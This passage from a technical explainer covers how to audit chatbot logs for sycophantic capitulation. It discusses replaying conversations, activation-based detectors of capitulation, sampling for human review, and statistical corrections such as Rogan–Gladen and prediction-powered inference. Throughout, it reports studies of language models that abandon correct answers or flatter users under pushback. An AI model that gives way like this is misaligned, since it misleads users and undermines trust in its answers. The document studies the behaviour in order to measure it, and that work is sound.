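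A replay can help explain a logged concession only if the model and its input are the same as before. Companies update and retire models, sometimes within months. The original reply may also have depended on a system prompt, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations or web pages it had retrieved, and a log of messages usually contains none of these. The company may be able to restore the original setup, but an outsider studying WildChat generally can't, and learns only how a different setup responds to the same words.

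The analyst should also cut the conversation at the objection, because the logged apology would influence anything the model wrote afterward. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) studies this influence by editing the messages that remain in the conversation after a model has given way.

Replaying a log on a different model is a demanding test of whether that model can correct course after a conversation has gone wrong, but it doesn't show what made the original model give way. Along with its guidance study, Anthropic stress-tested a new model on real guidance conversations that users had shared through a feedback button, and those users may not be typical. The new model receives the earlier conversation, including the old model's replies, and has to continue it. Anthropic calls this technique "prefilling" in similar tests on conversations about mental health.

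### Detectors that read internal activity

Replaying every dispute many times takes a lot of compute, so a detector that recognizes sycophancy in a single reply would be useful, but it would need more than the reply's wording. Jiang and colleagues trained text classifiers to distinguish replies that had reversed a model's anchor from replies that had kept it. They report accuracy as AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. Their best classifier averaged 0.70, and none did much better than guessing on GPT-5.6 Luna. Classifiers trained on one family of models averaged 0.60 on the others, although training on nine open models together raised the figure for GPT models to 0.79.

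The model's internal activity may contain more information. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces lists of numbers called activations. Researchers collect activations from examples with and without some behavior, then look for a direction that separates the two groups, often by subtracting one group's average from the other's. They score a new example by how far its activations lie along that direction.

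Three studies have done this for agreement and capitulation: *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026), and *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026). Their accuracies aren't directly comparable because their labels mean different things.

| Study | What the labels distinguish | Model | AUROC |
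|---|---|---|---|
| *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* | Agreeing with a false claim or a true one | Qwen3-30B | above 0.97 |
| Baez and colleagues | Giving way or holding firm against a false claim | Gemma 3 12B | 0.98 |
| | | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.91 |
| | Giving way or staying neutral on an opinion | Gemma 3 12B | 0.93 |
| | | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.92 |
| Aamir and Bin Adil | Abandoning or keeping a correct answer | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.778 |
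| | | Qwen2.5 14B | 0.720 |
| | | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.710 |
| | | Five models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters | 0.569 to 0.678 |

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* comes closest to distinguishing warranted concession from capitulation. It used prompts containing claims such as "I believe 18 − 12 = 5", half of them true, and labeled each reply by whether the model agreed and whether the claim was correct. The directions for genuine and sycophantic agreement in the model's activations were almost identical in the early layers but had separated by the middle layers, even though the replies can look the same. The researchers could also change one behavior without much affecting the other. Adding the sycophantic direction to the activations of Qwen3-30B changed its rate of sycophantic agreement by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over layers, and changed genuine agreement and praise by about one point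 at most.

The detector may be responding to conflict between the user's claim and the model's own answer, rather than to whether the user is mistaken. The team used only questions that the model answered correctly without the user's claim, so every false claim contradicted the model's answer and every true claim matched it. When the chatbot is wrong about the bridge and the user is right, the user's date also conflicts with the chatbot's answer, so the detector might well score the warranted concession as sycophantic. A checker that shares the chatbot's misconceptions would have the same bias.

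The separation was also weaker on harder questions about popular misconceptions, where the team dropped the requirement that the model know the answer. On these questions, adding the sycophantic direction changed sycophantic agreement only about 4.5 times as much as it changed other behaviors.

### Labels without any warranted concessions

Baez and colleagues built conversations in which a user made a false claim or stated a strong opinion, the assistant corrected it or took a neutral position, and the user pushed back with one of ten stock phrases. GPT-5 labeled the replies, and a human annotator agreed with 88% of the labels in a sample of 100. The user was always wrong in the factual disputes, and the opinions have no correct answer, so the labels only show whether the assistant gave way. The team also read the activations after the model had finished its reply. Detecting a concession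 is fairly easy when the input already includes the words "You're right, I was mistaken", and an analyst can usually find such concessions by reading the text.

The more useful result is that detectors carried over from one kind of dispute to another better in Gemma than in Llama. In Gemma, a detector trained on factual disputes scored 0.91 on opinions, and one trained on opinions scored 0.87 on facts. In Llama, the same transfers scored 0.61 and 0.70. Training on both kinds solved the problem in this experiment, but a log contains many more than two kinds of dispute.

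Aamir and Bin Adil tried a harder task, reading the activations just before the model began its reply. They asked eight models 568 trivia questions, objected to the answers in four ways (simple doubt, an appeal to authority, an emotional appeal or other people's opinions), and compared cases where a model abandoned a correct answer with cases where it kept a correct answer to the same question. They decided in advance to count a direction as usable only if it had an AUROC of at least 0.70 and beat a test with shuffled labels. Only the three models with at least 7 billion parameters met this standard.

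The direction therefore appeared as the models got larger, but the evidence for a general pattern is thin. The tests covered only two model families, the small Llama models were cut down from the 8B model, and the 14B Qwen model scored lower than the 7B one. Each comparison within a question also involved two different kinds of objection, so part of the signal may reflect their wording. A later check suggests that the wording doesn't explain all of it.

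The team also tested whether the models use the direction. Removing it from Qwen2.5 7B reduced the share of correct answers that the model abandoned from 17.8% to 13.0%, so about three quarters of the capitulations remained. Removing it from Llama 3.1 8B, where it had barely passed the prediction test, had no detectable effect. A direction that predicts capitulation better than chance may therefore play no part in causing it.

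Aamir and Bin Adil fitted the direction only on answers that were initially correct, which is the biggest gap for the analyst. The fit therefore excluded the 19.4% of wrong answers that Qwen2.5 7B corrected after an objection. If the direction is also active when a model makes a warranted concession, a high score means only that the model is about to change its answer.

They also ran the same model on the same conversations with less precise arithmetic, a common way to save computing power, and about one outcome label in ten changed. An analyst who replays a log on different hardware or software could therefore see a concession appear or disappear because of rounding alone.

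### From scripted disputes to logs

A log doesn't contain activations, so the analyst has to run the logged text through the original model again to obtain them. This requires the weights, which for most popular chatbots only the developer has. Even a developer would have to find out whether a detector trained on scripted disputes works on real users' disputes.

One reason for doubt is that different objections seem to work through different parts of a model. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied attention heads, which move information from one part of the text to another. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small set of early heads carried the user's stated answer. Switching these heads off removed most of the sycophantic agreement and barely reduced accuracy on ordinary questions. In effect, this replays the conversation with the same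 words but without the influence of the user's answer.

Eight of the ten most influential heads were the same whether the user gave an answer in a first message, gave it in a later objection or only described it. When the user asked "Are you sure?" without naming an answer, only four of the ten were the same, and some of the others seemed to suppress the model's original answer. A detector trained on conversations where users write "No, it was 1934" could therefore miss many concessions that follow a question like "Are you sure?" Chen and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so larger ones may differ.

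Long conversations are another problem because the directions can shift. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes a conversation about chakras during which a model's internal representations changed considerably. The change partly reversed when one exchange was added at the end, in which the user announced an evaluation and the model criticized its earlier replies. Such shifts matter for logs because an objection may come after fifty messages, whereas most scripted disputes end within two turns.

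A developer could test a detector on disputes in its own logs whose answers can be checked, using the model that produced them. If warranted concessions and capitulations get similar scores, the detector detects only that the model gave way. If their scores differ clearly, the detector might help with disputes whose answers can't be looked up, although the model is least likely to have learned the answers to those.

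## Human checking of a sample and correcting the estimate

People with the right expertise can settle many disputes that a checker gets wrong, but they can't read a whole log. If they judge a random sample of the logged concessions, the analyst can measure how often the checker is wrong and correct its count for the rest. For model A, this validation sample can correct the checker's 55% to an estimate near the true 75%. The correction depends on the accuracy of the reviewers' verdicts, though, and a sample that doesn't represent the log can make the estimate worse.

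### Drawing the sample

The sample for human review has to include both the concessions that the checker labeled capitulations and those it labeled warranted. A checker that persuasive users can bias makes most of its mistakes among the concessions it labels warranted, and people who reviewed only the capitulations would miss those mistakes.

The sample doesn't have to include each verdict in proportion to its share of the log. Suppose the analyst draws 50 concessions from each of the two verdicts, and the user is right in 48 of the first group and 25 of the second. The user is then right in 73% of the sample. Weighting the two groups by their shares of the log (55% and 45%) gives an estimate of 75% for the whole log.

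The sample also needs enough cases from every topic or product that the analyst wants to report on, because the checker's error rates vary between them. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends at least 30 human labels per group, and the accompanying software reports no corrected statistics below 15. Thirty labels are still very few, since on their own they give an estimated share of 75% a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

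Sending reviewers more conversations on a topic because it looked surprising halfway through the review can bias the sample, even though it seems reasonable. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most correction methods assume earlier answers don't influence which cases people label next, although some newer methods allow for this.

An analyst might also improve the checker's prompt after seeing where it disagreed with the reviewers. Arawjo compares this to cheating, because the checker will then make fewer mistakes on the sample than on the rest of the log. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) states more generally that poor predictions reduce only the estimate's precision, provided they are independent of the labeled data. The analyst therefore needs one set of labels for tuning the checker and another for correcting its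 estimate.

To estimate H and F, the analyst also needs a random sample of the pushbacks that the model resisted, because a sample of concessions can't show either one. Model A resisted 400 pushbacks, and reviewers would find that the user was right in about one in eight. That makes 50 users who were right but got no correction, so H is 450 out of 500 (90%) and F is 150 out of 500 (30%).

### What the reviewers see and record

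The reviewers should know the subject, so programmers should judge disputes about code and pharmacists should judge disputes about drugs. Two of them judge each case separately, and a third settles disagreements. Like the checker, they should first see only the two rewritten claims, in random order and with the date of the conversation. They can search for evidence and do things that a checker usually can't, such as telephoning the Westerby town archive. They should read the transcript only after recording a verdict, to confirm that the chatbot conceded and that the program extracted the right claims.

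The people labeling the sample shouldn't see the automated checker's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which had people check a language model's judgments, acknowledges that its labeling form displayed the model's verdict and so biased the labels toward it. In an audit of concessions, the same bias would make the checker look more accurate than it is, and the correction to the estimate would be too small.

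Reviewers also need a "cannot tell" option, and they should give a reason when they use it. If the subject is outside their expertise, the analyst can find another reviewer. If the answer depends on a file that the log doesn't include, another reviewer won't help. Suppose 12 of 100 sampled concessions remain unresolved and 66 of the other 88 were warranted. The warranted share is 75% among the resolved cases, but it could be anywhere from 66% to 78% in the whole sample.

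The checker can also fail to give a verdict. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, the close reading of WildChat described earlier, lost four of its almost one thousand conversations this way. A firewall rejected two transcripts, and a content filter suppressed the model's response to the other two. So small a loss hardly matters, but filters probably block disputes about medicine or weapons more often than disputes about bridges. The analyst should keep such cases in the sample and record them as a separate checker verdict.

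### How reliable the reviewers are

Human verdicts on real conversations are less reliable than the term "human-labeled" implies. In a study with planted errors, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had two annotators check an automated grader's verdicts on whether a revised answer had fixed the problem. One of the annotators specialized in code and mathematics.

The annotators' agreement with the grader fell from a kappa of 0.81 on planted errors to 0.24 on real feedback. These figures exclude the cases the annotators marked as unfamiliar, which were 16 of the 110 planted errors and two of the 65 pieces of real feedback. A planted error comes with a description of what is wrong, but a real user may write only "that's wrong," so the annotator has to work out the problem. Kappa measures only how well the annotators and the grader agree, so it can't show which of them was mistaken when they disagreed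 on real feedback.

The annotators also said they couldn't guarantee that a revision was free of new errors. The team gave up on having people compare two full responses, because the responses were too long and covered too many fields. Two short claims about one disputed point should be much easier to judge.

Agreement in the WildChat study was moderate at first, with a kappa of 0.52 across four sets of labels for 29 programming conversations. Some annotators had overlooked a phrase in a long transcript. Others disagreed about whether a user who asked if a program "works" was implying that the chatbot could run it. The team then dropped the categories that were hard to see in a log and rewrote the rest. On 30 new conversations, three annotators reached a kappa of 0.62 before discussing their labels, and 0.72 after discussion and a further change to the rules.

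Later, three members of the team each reviewed 100 conversations with the existing labels visible, and their kappas were between 0.91 and 0.97. According to the study, these figures measure agreement with labels the reviewers could see, not independent judgment. Readers have little reason to trust an audit's labels if it reports only this kind of agreement.

Even careful reviewers can't recover what the transcript leaves out. A user who pastes a link may believe the chatbot can open it, or may be testing whether it can. The team knew the chatbot couldn't open links only because WildChat's collectors had published how it was set up. Similarly, a reviewer who reads "it crashes on my machine" can't check that machine, or tell whether the user who wrote "No, it was 1934" has seen the plaque.

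These limits matter because the corrections below adjust the checker to match the reviewers, including their mistakes. Reviewers who recognize 90% of the users who are right, and wrongly credit 10% of the others, would put model A's warranted share at 70% instead of the true 75%. The corrected figure would also be 70%, and more labels would make the analyst more confident in it without making it more accurate. Once a hundred or so cases are labeled, getting a second opinion on each is often a better use of money than labeling more cases.

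### When nobody may read the log

A company's privacy promises may rule out this kind of review. During Anthropic's program for outside researchers, staff read every group description before release and removed or redacted between 1.8% and 3.3% of them in each study. The staff had no access to the conversations, so they could catch descriptions that revealed too much but couldn't check whether the descriptions were accurate.

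The analyst could show reviewers only the two rewritten claims, with names removed. This keeps most of the conversation private, but reviewers can't tell when the program has extracted the wrong claim, and a dispute about a small town may still identify someone. The analyst could instead sample from users who agreed to share their conversations, or from a public log such as WildChat, but would then have to assume that the checker makes mistakes at the same rates there as in the private log.

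### The Rogan–Gladen correction

A checker can label a concession as warranted because it recognizes that the user was right, or because it wrongly credits a user who wasn't. Its true-positive rate is the share of warranted concessions that it labels as warranted, and its false-positive rate is the share of all other concessions that it labels as warranted. If w is the true warranted share, then:

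observed share = w × true-positive rate + (1 − w) × false-positive rate

Solving for w gives:

w = (observed share − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade answers.

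The checker labeled 55% of model A's concessions as warranted. The checker's true-positive rate was 70% and its false-positive rate was 10%, so the corrected share is (0.55 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10), or 75%, which is the true value.

Suppose the analyst has no human labels from the log and borrows a true-positive rate from a synthetic test, where the checker recognized 95% of the valid corrections. The formula then gives 0.45 / 0.85, or about 53%. This estimate is less accurate than the uncorrected one, but readers will probably trust it more because the analyst has applied a correction. Real corrections are often vaguer than synthetic ones and depend on facts that are harder to find, so a checker will usually recognize a smaller share of them.

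Even error rates measured on the right log can be unreliable if they depend on only a few cases. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the measured error rate for one film catalog depended on three labels, and three of the four corrected shares fell below zero.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) carries this uncertainty through to the result. It corrected a language model's judgments on pairs of items from scientific reviews, using 70 pairs that were truly similar and 94 that weren't. It then repeated the calculation 10,000 times, each time redrawing the error rates and resampling whole papers instead of single pairs, since pairs from the same paper are related. An analyst should likewise resample whole users, because one argumentative user can supply many disputes.

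### Sharing error rates between models

The formula assumes that the checker's error rates are the same everywhere it is applied. In the version of model A whose users mostly discuss their own company's software, the checker recognizes only 50% of the users who are right, and reports a warranted share of 40%. With the correct error rates, the formula gives 75%. With the 70% recognition rate measured on other topics, it gives 50%, so model A would look no better than model B.

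Correcting with borrowed error rates can even make the worse model look better. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two small models on biology questions, where Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, with a gap between its true-positive and false-positive rates of 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The raw grades put Gemma about 13 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Using separate rates for each model avoided this false conclusion, but the interval was too wide to be useful.

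An analyst comparing two versions of a chatbot should therefore have people label concessions from both. The newer version may make subtler mistakes, which the checker is less likely to recognize when users point them out.

### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen formula uses the human labels only to measure the checker's error rates. Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, also uses how many users in the sample were right. Suppose reviewers judge 100 random concessions from a very large log in which the checker labels 55% of concessions as warranted.

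| | Reviewers: warranted | Reviewers: not warranted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker: warranted | 49 | 3 | 52 |
| Checker: not warranted | 23 | 25 | 48 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

The reviewers' labels alone give an estimate of 72%. The checker found 52 warranted concessions in the sample, so its estimate was 20 points too low. Prediction-powered inference adds those 20 points to the 55% from the whole log, giving 75%.

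This can be less precise than the human labels alone if the checker is poor. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve the problem by letting the data decide how much to rely on the checker. Their version starts from the reviewers' 72% and adds a fraction, λ, of the difference between the checker's share in the log and its share in the sample:

estimate = 72% + λ × (55% − 52%)

If λ is 0, the checker has no influence, and if λ is 1, the result is the untuned 75%. The best λ here is about 0.46, which gives 73%. The untuned estimate happens to equal the true value in this invented sample, but over many samples the tuned estimate would be closer on average.

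Yes-or-no labels allow a simpler calculation. The user was right in 94% of the sampled concessions that the checker called warranted (49 of 52) and in 48% of the others (23 of 48). Weighting these percentages by each verdict's share of the log (55% and 45%) gives 73% again. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples this calculation and the tuned method are equally precise, and that no standard alternative is more precise.

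Their formulas also show how much the checker contributes. The table uses 100 human labels, a very large log, and the checker's true rates of 70% and 10%. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true share.

| Method | Standard error | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.043 | 8.5 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.071 | 13.9 points |
| Prediction-powered, untuned | 0.046 | 9.0 points |
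| Prediction-powered, tuned | 0.037 | 7.2 points |

Two of the three corrections give less precise estimates than ignoring the checker and using only the human labels. The tuned correction is more precise, but only as precise as about 138 human labels would be without the checker. The checker therefore saves the analyst about 38 human judgments, but it requires extracting claims, hiding speakers and searching for evidence.

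A more accurate checker would save far more human labels. The saving depends on ρ², the squared correlation between the checker's verdicts and the reviewers'. In a very large log, the tuned method makes m human labels as informative as m / (1 − ρ²) labels used without the checker. Here ρ² is 0.27. Arawjo concludes from simulations that a judge is worth using when ρ² is at least about 0.4 and not worth the trouble when it is below 0.2. If a checker recognized 90% of the users who were right and wrongly credited only 5% of the others, ρ² would be 0.63, and 100 human labels would be as informative as about 270 without the checker.

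Results on real data are also discouraging. Chen and colleagues estimated how often people preferred one chatbot's answer to another's, using 10% of the human votes as labels. The tuned method's 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide on average. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, so they gave almost no information. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on similar votes, and none was accurate enough for the Rogan–Gladen correction to beat using the same number of human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

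Estimates from a strong checker still need correcting. In one of Arawjo's simulations, comparisons using a judge with a kappa of 0.81 against human labels falsely showed a difference between two groups about 37% of the time, when the rate should have been 5%.

The Rogan–Gladen formula can work even when the sample isn't representative of the log, as Lee and colleagues show in general. Suppose the analyst can sample only users who agreed to share their conversations, and just half of the concessions to them were warranted. If the checker's error rates are the same for these users as for everyone else, the formula still gives 75% for the whole log. Human labels alone would give 50%, the untuned method 65% and the tuned one 59%. The tuned method is the better choice for a random sample from the log, but Rogan–Gladen is safer for other samples, provided the analyst has good reason to believe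 that the error rates are the same in the sample and the log.

### Why several checkers can't replace the reviewers

Some statistical methods estimate error rates without any human labels. Dawid and Skene's method (1979) compares several judges' verdicts on the same cases and estimates the judges' error rates and the true share together. A judge who often disagrees with the others gets a high estimated error rate. Hui and Walter's method (1980) needs only two judges, but it also needs two groups of cases with different true shares, such as disputes about code and disputes about dates, and it assumes that each judge's error rates are the same in both groups.

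In their basic form, both methods assume that the judges err independently given the true label. If one judge fails to recognize that a user was right, another judge must be no more likely to fail on that case than on any other where the user was right. Judges trained on much the same text don't meet this condition.

Suppose 120 of model A's 450 warranted concessions depend on facts that no language model knows and no search finds, and every checker wrongly sides with the chatbot's original claim in all of them. In the other 480 disputes, three checkers err independently. Each correctly sides with 315 of the 330 users who were right and wrongly sides with 15 of the 150 who weren't. Each therefore labels 330 of the 600 concessions as warranted, the same 55% as before, and has a true-positive rate of 70%.

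Given three checkers that nearly always agree, the Dawid–Skene method estimates that 55% of the concessions were warranted and that each checker recognizes about 95% of the users who were right. These estimates reproduce the pattern of verdicts exactly. The 120 hidden cases have the same verdicts as capitulations on which all three checkers agree, so no analysis of the verdicts alone could detect the mistake, but 100 human labels would make it obvious.

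Adjusting the calculation for shared errors doesn't solve the problem. Three checkers' yes-or-no verdicts give seven independent frequencies, and the method already needs all seven to estimate the warranted share and two error rates per checker. More checkers give more frequencies, but they can't reveal a mistake that all of them make.

A panel may also be less varied than it looks. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) points out that the 44 evaluators supplied with one benchmark came from a few models with different prompts.

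### What an audit should report

Arawjo and Fiedler both offer checklists for studies in which a language model acts as judge. An audit of concessions needs most of their items and some of its own:

- The chatbot's version, the dates of the conversations, and the definition of a concession, including how the analyst treated bare apologies and switches to a third answer.
- The number of pushbacks and concessions the classifier found, and how many it missed or wrongly included in a hand-checked sample.
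- The checker's exact version and prompt, whether it could search, and which labels the analyst used to tune it.
- How the analyst drew the validation sample, with its size and weights for each topic and checker verdict, and any departure from the plan.
- Who the reviewers were, what they could see, and how well they agreed before discussing their verdicts.
- The share of cases that nobody could settle, the reasons, and the range of results that these cases allow.
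- The checker's true-positive and false-positive rates for each model and topic, with confidence intervals and the number of human labels behind each.
- The checker's raw share, the reviewers' share and the corrected share side by side, with the correction method and the confidence intervals.
- H and F for each model, if the audit compares models.
- A separate count of disputes that have no right answer.
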